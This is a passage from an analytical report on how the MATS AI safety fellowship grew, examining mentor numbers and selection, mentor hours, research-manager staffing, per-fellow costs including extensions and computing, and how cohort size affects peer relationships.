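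The ratio also leaves out the extension phase, when fellows still meet with a mentor, but less often. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension, according to MATS (2026), a guide for applicants. At that rate, about 74 of the 98 fellows from summer 2025 were still working with mentors when the winter 2026 cohort of 87 arrived. Mentors who take part in consecutive cohorts therefore build up a group of current and former fellows.

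The most important omission is how many hours mentors give, since attention per fellow depends on that as well as on how many fellows share the time. In MATS's survey of the winter 2023–24 cohort, fellows reported a median of 2 hours a week of communication with their mentor and an average of 3. With 3.2 fellows per mentor, an average of 3 hours per fellow comes to about 9.5 hours a week for the average mentor, or less if some of those hours were group meetings.

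That average is well above MATS's minimum of an hour a week, which its *Frequently asked questions* still lists for winter 2027. MATS's summer 2025 page gives the same minimum, though MATS may have added that text later. A fellow who doesn't share a mentor but gets only the minimum hour receives a third of the average from winter 2023–24, when mentors had about three fellows each.

Mentors' planned hours vary widely across the stream descriptions for summer 2026. In a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason, the default is one hour alone with each fellow every week and a two-hour group meeting. A stream that tests interpretability techniques has one scheduled group hour a week, though its mentor often arranges extra meetings. At the Alignment Research Center, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and spend about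 a quarter of their time working with other researchers there or learning about their work. These descriptions are plans written to attract applicants. MATS could get a much better test of whether attention has fallen by repeating the winter 2023–24 question about hours in an end-of-program survey.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

If mentors are the reason MATS could grow, it matters whether newer mentors are as good as the first ones. MATS has described in some detail how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25.

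That season, 87 people applied to be mentors. The application asked about their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise, and how many fellows they expected to take. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, or about 2.6 each, while MATS had planned for 80.

MATS then asked outside researchers to judge the applicants. It listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Most concentrated on applicants in their own areas. They rated each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and stated their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.

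MATS generally accepted all mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its panel of advisors was biased. It chose these cutoffs based on its target of 80 places. It used the advisors' ratings and suggestions to decide how many fellows each accepted mentor would have. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from earlier fellows and research managers.

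MATS then accepted one very prominent researcher who applied late. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it offered more places to others and brought in people from its waiting list. It had requests for 223 fellows but still ended up three short of 80, which suggests that the surplus of applications is a poor measure of spare capacity. Many of the requests came from people MATS didn't want as mentors, and some of those it did want had less time than it hoped.

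The results differed by research area. The figures below combine MATS's counts of applicants, mentors and fellows. The applicant counts add up to 86, one fewer than the total.

| Research area | Applicants | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 2.6 |
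| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.3 |
| AI agency (how agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.7 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, and its accepted mentors had the largest streams. MATS could easily have added mentors in this field if it had wanted more interpretability research. Governance was harder to expand, at least at first. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested. Before the next year's programs, it approached 25 and heard back from seven more who might take part. By winter 2024–25, the area had 15 applicants. A program that wants to grow and keep a balance between fields will run out of mentors in some fields well before others.

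MATS calls this arrangement a "chain of trust": advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. This lets MATS's staff run a program in fields where they aren't experts, but a poor choice of mentor can lead to a poor choice of fellow. At first, MATS kept its advisors anonymous so that they would be frank. After a reader objected that outsiders could judge little from statistics about the advisors' backgrounds, MATS published the names of ten of the twelve, including Nanda and others who have been MATS mentors. MATS says it ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves.

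### Are the added mentors as good?

Kidd has said that MATS accepted 100% of its mentor applicants in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. The decline was not steady, as the counts for two cohorts in between give rates of 44% for winter 2024–25 and 50% for summer 2025.

A falling acceptance rate is no better evidence of quality for mentors than for fellows. The seven mentors MATS started with came from a small community and may have been excellent even if MATS turned nobody down. The 27% acceptance rate also may not apply to the summer 2026 cohort, which matters most. With a little over 50 mentors in winter 2026, that rate implies about 190 applicants. To fill 100 places at the same rate in the summer, MATS would have needed about 370. Unless the number of applicants roughly doubled within months, MATS accepted a larger share of them in the summer.

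The rating cutoffs are better evidence about the last mentors accepted. In winter 2024–25, the advisors rated some of the accepted mentors between 5 and 7, below the level that earned automatic acceptance. By that measure, these mentors were weaker than the rest. MATS wanted them partly for the variety of their research, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily make them a worse addition. The advisors rated people's research and promise as mentors before the program, and nobody has published a comparison of those ratings with how the mentors then performed. Still, if MATS doubled its number of mentors without a matching rise in strong applicants, it must have accepted people it ranked lower.

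Larger cohorts also include more first-time mentors. In winter 2023–24, seven of MATS's 23 mentors had taken part before. If MATS grew from just over 50 mentors in winter 2026 to 100 that summer, at least close to half of the summer mentors had not mentored in the winter. A few may have returned after a break, but MATS would have had no ratings from earlier fellows for most of this group. MATS can drop a poor mentor after one cohort, but a fast-growing program has more mentors who haven't yet been through that check.

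MATS could answer the question better by comparing the average ratings of the mentors it accepted for winter 2024–25 and summer 2025. It already has these ratings, and they would be roughly comparable because the ten advisors it named for the winter cohort also rated mentor applicants for the summer one.

A fellow with a less experienced mentor might otherwise have been the sixth person in a famous researcher's stream, or had no place at all. A longer list of mentors also allows closer matches in research interests. Of the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026, 40 went to the stream they had ranked first, and 66 to one of their top three. Another 18 joined streams they hadn't listed, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Judging whether matches have improved would require the same figures for a smaller cohort.

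### Fellows' ratings of their mentors

MATS reports that fellows in summer 2023 rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and that 61% thought at least half the program's value came from their mentor. In winter 2023–24, the average rating was 8.1, and 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the others chose their peers. The two surveys asked different questions about the value of mentorship, so the lower percentage in the second isn't evidence of a decline.

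The two averages are nearly identical, but they come from cohorts of 60 and 63 fellows, before MATS brought in most of its current mentors, so they can't show whether ratings stayed as high afterwards. MATS's guide for applicants gives a later average of 9.4 out of 10, but this is for the experience as a whole, so comparing it with 8.1 would exaggerate any improvement in mentoring.

Even a full series of ratings would need careful interpretation. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get an extension, so those who doubt that a survey is private may rate their mentor generously. An average can also hide a few very bad matches. Comparing new with returning mentors in the same cohort, or mentors who have one fellow with mentors who have five, would be more useful than comparing averages across years.

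### What an hour of a mentor's time costs

MATS doesn't pay its mentors. Kidd has described them as the program's main client, ahead of the fellows, and says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. He says the best mentors will work only with the best applicants, and MATS can't make them take others. If admitting a larger cohort means accepting weaker fellows, the mentors with the most options may therefore be the first to leave.

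Mentoring takes time from research. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 74% said that mentoring had already taken time from projects they were working on outside MATS. Some would otherwise have mentored for a different program that winter, when Constellation was running two in Berkeley. A program that draws new mentors from other programs may therefore add little mentoring to the field.

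At 3 hours a week for ten weeks, a fellow takes 30 hours of a mentor's time and puts in 400 hours of their own. By a rough calculation that counts only research output, supervision makes up for the mentor's lost work if it raises the fellow's hourly output by an amount equal to 7.5% of the mentor's. That seems a low bar for a capable fellow. But the calculation leaves out the time mentors spend reading applications and thinking about the fellow's project between meetings, as well as the benefit of training a future researcher.

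The survey also allows a guess at the dollar value of mentors' time. MATS asked mentors how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their research manager's help, and how many productive hours that help had given them. Among those who reported extra hours, the answers implied about $690 an hour, so 30 hours of mentoring would be worth about $21,000 per fellow. This is probably too high, because research managers did more for mentors than save them time. At half that rate, each fellow would still use about $10,000 worth of donated time that isn't in any budget.

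The number of fellows per mentor affects this cost as well. Take the schedule of the agent foundations stream, with an hour alone with each fellow and two hours as a group. A mentor with n fellows spends n + 2 hours a week in meetings:

- With four fellows per mentor, 120 fellows need 30 mentors, who spend 6 hours a week each, or 180 in total.
- With 1.2 fellows per mentor, they need 100 mentors, who spend an average of 3.2 hours each, or 320 in total.

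Every fellow gets three hours a week in both cases. Assigning fewer fellows to each mentor reduces each mentor's workload, which may be why so many people now volunteer, but it uses 78% more of the field's senior time. Mentors with a single fellow could save some of that time by dropping the group meeting, but the fellow would then get one hour a week instead of three.

MATS tells donors that mentors benefit because fellows are often good research assistants and future hires, and because MATS handles the advertising and logistics and helps mentors select applicants. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 8.2 out of 10 on average. That average probably leaves out most people who had decided that mentoring wasn't worth their time, since they were unlikely to be mentors that winter.

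### How many fellows one mentor can supervise

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organizations need. According to its summary, a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of junior people before the quality of mentoring falls, and an organization that grows too quickly may overwhelm its senior staff. The summary, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, gives no figure for the limit.

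Nanda's experience seems to suggest the opposite. By summer 2026, he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows and wanted to take more. In a comment on MATS's funding page, he wrote that the program had let him mentor many more people than he would have alone, and he believed this had greatly increased his impact and theirs. He made a small donation at the same time, so he was hardly neutral, but he has also supervised more fellows than almost anyone.

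His methods explain a lot of the difference. Before the winter 2023–24 program, he ran a five-week online training phase for 30 people. He gave lectures and did research in front of them, and they worked on problems together. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and he chose 10 fellows based mainly on their sprint work. Accepted pairs then continued their sprint projects. A lecture takes him the same time for 30 people as for three, and two fellows on a shared project need only one set of meetings. He had also seen each fellow do research before the main program began.

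The interviews were mostly about employers, who supervise junior staff all year and have to find work for them afterwards. A MATS mentor takes people on for ten or twelve weeks, and a research manager handles part of the work. Mentoring capacity is limited in both settings, but mentors can take on more people when they can teach in groups and choose people who need little help. Nanda is also unusual, and a program that gave every mentor ten fellows because he managed it would probably get disappointing results.

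MATS has treated its mentors differently. When money was short in winter 2023–24, it allocated places by how much one more fellow would add to each stream. It might give an experienced mentor four fellows before a newer mentor got one, but it might also prefer a new mentor's first fellow to an experienced mentor's eighth. It has also told donors that it sets a soft limit on the number of fellows in streams where the mentor is less engaged, unless the applicants seem able to direct themselves. Both rules are sensible and suggest that a single target for fellows per mentor would be a mistake.

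### AI Safety Camp's lower bar

AI Safety Camp, the part-time online program, has expanded supervision differently, by accepting project leads who wouldn't meet MATS's standard for mentors. One of its organizers said in a forum discussion that MATS relied on a few well-known mentors and had to arrange everything else around their limited time. The camp has a lower bar, so it can find many more leads and run a much bigger program.

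The organizer acknowledged that some leads are learning to run a project while their teams are learning to do research, which can cause problems. The camp's structure is meant to handle these problems, and the organizer thought it was working. But the organizer is an insider and gave no figures comparing teams with new leads to other teams.

One advantage of this route over MATS's is that it does more to train supervisors. Several leads told the organizers that the camp had helped them develop as supervisors, and Kidd has said the same of some MATS alumni who had led projects at the camp or at SPAR. He believes that the shortage of good research leads is one of the main limits on the size of the field. If so, a program that gives people their first experience of leading a project may add more to the supply of mentors than one that recruits established researchers, even if its own participants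 get weaker supervision. People can also move between roles, as one person did who led a project at the camp one year and joined someone else's team the next.

When the organizer described the contrast between the two programs, it was sharper, and MATS had about 20 mentors. A program with 100 mentors can no longer depend only on a few famous researchers. MATS still screens its mentors and the camp still accepts less experienced leads, but as MATS adds mentors, it will increasingly face the camp's problem of supporting people who are new to supervising.

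## Staff support and the cost of each fellow

Mentors who are new to supervising need more help from a program's staff, and so do their fellows. At MATS, most of that help comes from research managers, so their salaries are part of the cost of each fellow. Other costs hardly change when a program adds a fellow. A larger cohort costs less per fellow only if those costs are substantial and stay fixed as the program grows.

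### What grows with the cohort

Each added fellow needs a stipend, housing, meals, travel, a desk and computing power, and someone has to arrange them. MATS's team list from late 2026 includes an operations employee who handles urgent housing needs and three people who look after computing. Visa problems also come up one fellow at a time and were a common reason for working remotely in the 2024 extension. MATS found that billing each fellow separately for a desk in the London office made extra work for everyone involved.

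Much of the rest costs about the same for 120 fellows as for 60. A program needs one application form, one curriculum, one database and one group of leaders. A guest speaker can give the same seminar to an audience of any size. Low attendance was part of the reason MATS cut its seminars from 23 in summer 2023 to 12 the following winter, so more people could have attended at almost no extra cost. Automated review has also turned some admissions work into a fixed cost.

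These costs stay fixed only up to a point. When MATS advertised for someone to maintain its databases and forms, the job included rebuilding older systems. MATS also extended its closing symposium from one day to two in winter 2023–24 to avoid running fellows' ten-minute talks in two rooms at once. At that length, talks alone would take 20 hours for 120 fellows. By summer 2025, MATS had replaced most of the talks with posters.

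### From optional coaching to research management

The person who now leads MATS's research team joined at the end of 2022, around when the winter 2022–23 cohort took place. By summer 2023, MATS's coaching service, called Scholar Support, had five coaches for 60 fellows. Fellows could book individual meetings about planning, productivity, careers or communication. The coaches generally didn't meet with mentors, and they kept what fellows told them confidential.

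MATS kept support separate from evaluation because fellows who are struggling may hide it from their mentors, whose opinions help decide who gets an extension and sometimes who gets a grant. A coach with no say in those decisions is easier to talk to.

The separation also meant that useful information didn't reach mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made it hard for anyone to notice that both had the same problem. In the autumn 2023 extension, a MATS employee in London instead met every week with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. The employee asked about the research itself and sent Perez regular reports on the fellows' progress and obstacles.

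MATS made research management its main form of support in winter 2023–24. It planned to pass information to mentors only with the fellow's consent. MATS kept community managers, who help with conflicts and mental health, separate from evaluation where it thought this appropriate.

The next extension had 36 fellows, up from 26. MATS set up research management more formally in London, with two full-time staff, and offered it to every extension fellow by default. Fellows found it more helpful than they had during the main program, largely because their mentors were less involved by then.

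Research managers are now closer to the program's decisions than the coaches were. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) asks senior managers to tell the research director about fellows and projects at risk. The leaders of a program with more than a hundred fellows would have trouble spotting those cases themselves. But a fellow who knows that a problem may be reported to the leaders has a reason to keep quiet about it. The original separation between coaches and program decisions was meant to prevent this.

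### What the surveys measured

MATS asked similar questions about coaching in summer 2023 and research management in winter 2023–24. Where two figures appear, the first is the average and the second is the median.

| Question | Fellows on coaching | Fellows on research management | Mentors on research management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of ten (average) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
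| Productive hours gained over the program | 22 / 8 | 21 / 10 | 8.9 / 4 |
| Grant they would value equally | $3,705 / $750 | $1,711 / $1,000 | $5,900 / $3,000 |
| Increase in work accomplished | no figure | 14% / 10% | 12% / 10% |

By these measures, the new system was about as useful to the typical fellow as the old one, and it also helped mentors. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large answers. One fellow in summer 2023 valued coaching at $40,000 and confirmed that the figure wasn't a typo.

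Two of the winter answers are not very consistent. MATS considered the questions about hours and work accomplished nearly equivalent, but 21 hours is only about 5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week, while a 14% increase would be 56 hours. The answers may differ because a research manager can raise output without adding hours, for example by persuading someone to drop a weak project. Fellows may also find it hard to estimate either number.

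That matters for judging whether the staff are worth their cost. In a recruitment post, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, cited a later estimate that fellows get 18% more done because of research management. He reasoned that a research manager with about six fellows adds roughly as much as one more fellow would. He called the numbers plausible but not obviously right. If the gain is 14%, a manager adds as much as 0.84 of a fellow, and if it is 5%, only 0.3.

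Some of the benefit of staff support comes from saving mentors time rather than giving fellows additional help. Of the mentors who answered, 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have provided the same support themselves, while 57% said they probably wouldn't have. Among fellows, 7% thought their mentor would have stepped in and done it better.

Fellows need very different amounts of help, especially with their well-being. The median fellow reported gaining no productive hours from the community manager in either cohort, although the reported gains totaled 202 hours in summer 2023 and 170 in the winter. About 15% of the summer fellows accounted for most of the meetings. At that rate, about nine fellows would need frequent help in a cohort of 60, and about 18 in a cohort of 120.

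The evidence from the 2024 extension is weaker. Only 16 fellows completed the closing survey, most of them based in London, where the research managers worked. Follow-up surveys and interviews five months later reached 18. Fellows praised the managers' help with accountability, setting priorities and working with their mentors. Some junior fellows weren't sure how to use a research manager, and MATS also heard that managers should be more proactive and do more to connect remote fellows with other people.

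None of these surveys had a comparison group, and all covered cohorts of about 60 fellows or fewer. They suggest that fellows and mentors valued the service, but they can't show whether its quality declined in cohorts twice that size.

### Fellows per research manager

MATS had eight full-time staff when its cohorts had about 60 fellows, according to its funding page. The late 2026 team list has about 70 people. Of these, 28 are listed as research managers, and three more appear in the same part of the list without a job title.

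The number of staff therefore grew about ninefold while the summer cohort doubled. That comparison exaggerates the change in staff per fellow, because MATS now runs a third cohort each year. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, another job advertisement, gives a figure of about 300 fellows a year. Counting all fellows in a year, MATS went from about 15 fellows per employee in 2023 to a little over four.

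The number of people each research manager supports at any one time is more informative. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026) puts recent extensions at 70 to 80 fellows, whom research managers support in addition to the main cohort. MATS hasn't given the size of its autumn cohort, so the late 2026 row below assumes 87 to 120 fellows.

| Period | Fellows supported | Coaches or research managers | Fellows for each |
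|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| 2024 extension | 16 in London, 36 in all | 2 | 8 to 18 |
| Filan's estimate, undated | no figure | no figure | about 6 |
| Late 2026 | about 157 to 200 | 28 | about 6 to 7 |

The late 2026 estimate is close to Filan's. If both are roughly right, each fellow now gets more of a staff member's time than in 2023, even though the program is much bigger. Coaching was optional in 2023, and 49 of the 60 fellows used it, so the actual ratio that summer was nearer ten.

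Six fellows per manager is an average, and MATS doesn't seem to treat it as a limit. It expects a team of research managers to support roughly 20 to 64 fellows, depending on what the fellows and their mentors need. In a team of four, each manager would have 5 to 16 fellows. A manager with 16 could still meet each fellow for half an hour every week, but would have much less time to read drafts and talk to mentors.

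Some of the growth in staff is unrelated to how much support fellows get. In winter 2023–24, a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid the fellows' stipends. MATS now has its own staff for finance, recruitment and security. An organization's staff grows when it takes over work that others did for it, even if the total amount of work stays the same.

### Extra layers of management

A program with three or four research managers can have them all report to one director, but a program with 28 needs a layer of managers in between. Each senior research manager at MATS starts with a team of three or four, and MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) gives a range of one to four for people hired directly into the senior role.

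The advertised salaries give an idea of what this layer costs. A research manager in Berkeley earns $130,000 to $180,000 a year, with a midpoint of $155,000. For a senior research manager, the range is $160,000 to $200,000, with a midpoint of $180,000. Suppose four research managers have six fellows each:

- Without a senior manager, the team's salaries come to $620,000 a year, or about $5,000 per fellow for a ten-week program.
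- With a senior manager who has no fellows, they come to $800,000 a year, or about $6,400 per fellow.

The extra layer raises the cost of research management by 29%. The increase would be smaller if senior managers also took on fellows, as some do. MATS may also have fewer senior managers than its advertisements suggest, since only one of the 28 research managers on its team list has a senior title.

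Growth creates other jobs that consist mostly of connecting people. MATS's extension program managers, who report to an extension lead, link fellows, research managers and operations staff. One of their possible projects is to automate the assignment of research managers to fellows, which a program with only two research managers would not need.

A larger staff also needs its own support. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for the organization's first dedicated recruiter, who would fill more than 40 positions in a year and double the team. That implies MATS had about 40 employees at the time. Its existing hiring process was designed for a smaller organization and could not handle that many hires. MATS was also looking for a head of human resources and a new chief operating officer. It sees the same difficulty at other AI safety organizations, which it describes as "increasingly bottlenecked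 by management and scaling" in its description of its new track for founders.

These costs rise in jumps. A program that has just hired a senior manager and a recruiter may be able to take on another 20 fellows cheaply, while one whose managers are already at capacity may have to hire several people to do the same. The cost of expansion depends on how many more fellows a program's current staff can support, as well as on its size.

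### Average and marginal cost

In the simplest model, a program has a fixed cost F, and each of its n fellows adds a marginal cost c. The average cost is:

average cost = F / n + c

Kidd estimated the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800 for 2026. The table combines this estimate with an invented fixed cost of $2 million per cohort.

| | 60 fellows | 120 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per fellow | $33,333 | $16,667 |
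| Marginal cost | $40,800 | $40,800 |
| Average cost | $74,133 | $57,467 |
| Total cost | $4.4 million | $6.9 million |

Doubling the cohort reduces the average cost by 22% in this example, because twice as many fellows share the same fixed cost. A donor who wants to fund one more fellow should look at the marginal cost, which is $40,800 at either size, while a donor deciding whether to fund the whole program should look at the average.

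The saving disappears if the fixed cost doubles to $4 million along with the cohort, and half of it disappears if the fixed cost rises to $3 million. An extra layer of research managers would cancel less than a tenth of the saving, at $1,400 per fellow. MATS's wider hiring could cancel all of it. At $150,000 each, 40 new employees cost $6 million a year, or $2 million for each of three cohorts, which would be enough if their work were all fixed overhead. But many of the new staff are research managers, whose work grows with the number of fellows, so their cost belongs mostly in c.

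### Why the cost of an added fellow rose

MATS has published several figures for the cost of adding a fellow:

| Program | Stated cost per added fellow | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | After the program |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Fundraising estimate |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Fundraising estimate |
| 2026 programs | $40,800 | Fundraising estimate |

The first two figures come from MATS's funding page and the third from a fundraising comment by Kidd. The increase from first to last is 82%. This does not by itself show a diseconomy of scale, in which a larger program makes each extra place more expensive to provide, because a place in 2026 also included more than a place in 2023–24.

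The program grew from ten weeks in winter 2023–24 to a planned twelve in summer 2026. The cost per week rose 52%, from $2,240 to $3,400.

The stipend rose mainly because the program became two weeks longer. At $30 an hour, a full-time fellow in winter 2023–24 received $12,000 over ten weeks. In summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 over twelve weeks, only $50 more per week.

Computing probably accounts for much more of the change. Fellows in summer 2026 each had a computing budget of $12,000, while in winter 2023–24 MATS reimbursed computing costs and gave no figure per person. If the $40,800 covers the stipend and the whole computing budget, $13,800 remains for everything else. The winter 2023–24 figure minus the stipend is $10,400, or about $12,500 over twelve weeks at the same weekly rate. Inflation might explain the remaining difference of about $1,300.

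This calculation assumes that both stated costs include the stipend. MATS didn't itemize the costs, and AI Safety Support handled stipends for the earlier cohort. But MATS said that lower stipends let it accept more fellows that winter, which suggests that stipends came out of the same budget. The calculation shows that the stated costs could have risen this much without diseconomies of scale, but it can't rule them out.

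Even the 2026 figure may soon be too low, because MATS raised each fellow's computing budget from about $4,000 to $8,000 a month for autumn 2026. At that rate, a fellow could spend around $18,000 in ten weeks. Some of this cost can go uncounted when services are donated. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI gave MATS access to its paid products, which MATS valued at $120,000.

The funding page also lists a cost of about $35,000 to put one fellow through the whole program, excluding staff time. This figure appears alongside a description of a cohort of 60, so it is older than the identical figure for summer 2025, and it looks more like an average than a marginal cost. If it applied to the same cohort as the $22,400, the difference of $12,600 per fellow would imply about $760,000 in fixed costs other than staff. This is only a rough guess, because the two figures may come from different cohorts.

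It is unclear whether the $40,800 includes any staff time. After the stipend and computing, $13,800 is left to cover twelve weeks of housing, food and travel, and those could easily use it up in Berkeley. If the $40,800 includes no staff time, research management would add about $6,000 per fellow, or $7,700 with a senior manager, not counting mentors' unpaid hours.

The largest cost left out is probably the extension. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of the grants recommended by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records $2,321,550 for extensions of the winter 2024–25 cohort. That is about $30,000 for each of the cohort's 77 fellows, including those who didn't continue. Admitting one more fellow in 2026 could therefore cost about $71,000 in total, if a typical share of fellows continue and the grant is a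 fair guide to extension costs.

Other organizations also used to fund extensions. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 42 applied for their own extension grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and 30 received them.

### Estimating the full cost

Grants are a poor measure of what a program spends, because a program may have several funders and may spend money long after receiving it. For example, in November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 for MATS's winter 2023–24 program. That is about $11,600 for each of the 63 fellows, or about half of what MATS said each additional fellow cost.

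The next two cohorts, in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25, are better documented. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $3,382,029 for running them. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* adds $660,000 for research costs in the winter. Including the extension grant, the total is about $6.4 million for roughly 167 fellows, or $38,000 each. The true cost must have been higher, because MATS had other donors and the extension grant covered only one of the two cohorts.

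The public record probably lists one award twice. Open Philanthropy's site has a pair of grants from May 2024, worth $2,381,609, to AI Safety Support for MATS. Good Ventures' June entry has nearly the same wording but gives a larger amount and lists MATS itself as the recipient. If the awards are separate, the total comes to about $52,000 per fellow.

A summary of tax data is even less useful. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a page on a fundraising website, lists an operating budget of $2.9 million and revenue of $6.3 million for MATS's 2024 filing year. About 153 fellows finished that year, so the budget works out to about $19,000 per fellow. That is less than MATS's own figure for one extra fellow, so other organizations must have paid some of the costs. MATS's *Financial Transparency* includes a 2023 tax form that only very small nonprofits file, so MATS's own legal entity evidently handled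 little money that year.

The same page shows how quickly the budget has grown. It itemizes at least $20.5 million in cash donations for 2025, including $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving in July. The July payment may be an installment of a two-year, $23.6 million grant reportedly awarded in May 2025, since it is half that amount, but MATS doesn't describe it as one. Dividing the $20.5 million among the 175 fellows who finished in 2025 gives about $117,000 each. This probably overstates the 2025 cost per fellow, because much of the money arrived after the summer cohort had started and was likely meant for later programs.

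Another approach is to add up the parts for 2026:

- About 70 staff at $150,000 each, shared among 300 fellows a year, cost $35,000 per fellow.
- The stated marginal cost is $40,800.
- Extensions cost about $30,000 for each fellow admitted.

The total is about $106,000. It leaves out employee benefits and much of the office rent, and it counts some costs twice if the $40,800 already includes staff. The salary figure is a guess based on job advertisements. A reasonable range for the full average cost is $70,000 to $120,000 per fellow, and narrowing it much further would require MATS's accounts.

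The same method suggests that growth hasn't made MATS cheaper per person. In 2023, eight staff at the same salary would have cost about $10,000 for each of 118 fellows. Adding the $35,000 for other expenses brings the total to about $45,000 per fellow, compared with about $76,000 in 2026 before extensions. Actual salaries in 2023 may have been lower, which would make the increase larger. Work done by outside organizations would make it smaller.

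Any savings from spreading fixed costs over more fellows were therefore probably smaller than the cost of other changes. MATS chose some of those changes, such as a longer program, bigger computing budgets and more research managers per fellow. Others, such as hiring a recruiter, more plausibly resulted from growth itself. Without a breakdown of spending, there is no good way to tell how much each change contributed.

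### Remote and unpaid programs

SPAR, the unpaid remote program, has no stipends, housing or desks to pay for, so its main costs are computing and staff time.

A hypothetical remote program shows how much this could save. Suppose it has 300 participants who each work ten hours a week for twelve weeks. Each participant adds $3,000 in costs, a quarter of MATS's computing budget per fellow in summer 2026. Fixed costs are $2 million, as in the earlier example, though this is almost certainly too high. The in-person program has 120 fellows who work full-time for twelve weeks.

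| | In person, full-time | Remote, part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per participant | $57,467 | $9,667 |
| Hours worked by each participant | 480 | 120 |
| Cost per hour of participants' work | $120 | $81 |

The remote program costs about a sixth as much per participant but two thirds as much per hour. If its fixed costs were $500,000, its cost per hour would fall to $39, so it could be much cheaper. But an hour of research may be worth less from someone who fits it around a job or a degree than from someone who can concentrate on it all day.

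Not paying stipends changes who can take part. When MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, 35% said they would have taken part without one, and the average answer was $2,160 a month. An unpaid full-time program would therefore have lost about two thirds of these alumni. The survey probably understates the effect, because alumni already knew how much they had gained from the program, and it didn't include people who had turned MATS down over money.

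Based on the survey, MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24, a rate that would still have satisfied 85% of the alumni. MATS said the change made room for about 18 more fellows, but its own cost figures imply about ten. The cut saves $4,000 per fellow over ten weeks, so a budget that covers 63 fellows at $22,400 each would cover about 53 at $26,400. MATS may also have counted savings from other parts of the program. Either way, the cut created more places than most of the individual donations MATS has reported, though MATS heard that at least one potential applicant had decided not to apply because of it.

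## What a larger cohort does to peer relationships and culture

Each added fellow costs money and uses a mentor's time, but also gives the other fellows one more person to learn from. This benefit is limited because fellows have limited time to get to know each other. As a cohort grows, each fellow has more people to choose from but knows a smaller share of them.

### Possible and actual relationships

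A cohort of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Growing from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to the planned 120 in summer 2026 nearly quadruples the cohort but multiplies the number of possible pairs by about fifteen.

Most of those pairs never become working relationships. Suppose each fellow can stay in close contact with ten others, whatever the size of the cohort.

| Fellows | Possible pairs | Pairs in close contact | Share of the others each fellow knows well |
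|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 465 | 155 | 33% |
| 60 | 1,770 | 300 | 17% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 600 | 8% |

In this example, a larger cohort doesn't give fellows more close contacts, but it can give them better ones if they find the people who suit them.

Suppose 3% of fellows would make excellent collaborators for a given person. The chance that the cohort includes at least one of them is 60% with 31 fellows, 83% with 60 and 97% with 120, so the second doubling helps less than the first even if the person finds every match. If that person has real conversations with only 30 others, chosen at random, the chance of finding a match stays at 60% however large the cohort is.

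Brief introductions are much easier to scale than close contact. Talking to everyone for five minutes takes about five hours in a cohort of 60 and ten hours in a cohort of 120, which is manageable over a couple of weeks. MATS ran a speed-meeting workshop for finding collaborators in summer 2023, when it had 60 fellows. Events like this become more useful as the cohort grows.

Kidd has argued for meeting in person because it allows more connections. He told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that even if he met all 300 people in a remote program, they would make far fewer connections than if they came to the San Francisco Bay Area and met a thousand others. He admitted that he couldn't hold 300 meetings, and fellows have the same problem. His argument supports running a program in Berkeley more than it supports enlarging one, because the thousand other people are there whether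 the cohort has 60 fellows or 120.

### What alumni say about their peers

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the types of connection listed. Overall, 82% of respondents considered peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

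The 63% includes collaborators from outside the cohort, such as researchers whom fellows met at networking events. About 85 alumni didn't respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had met a collaborator, to 83%, if all of them had. Alumni who had stayed in the field and made friends there were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may well be below 63%.

These programs were also small. The pilot had five participants, and the largest of the four cohorts had 60 fellows. The survey shows that peers can matter a great deal in cohorts of that size, but it has no data on cohorts twice as large.

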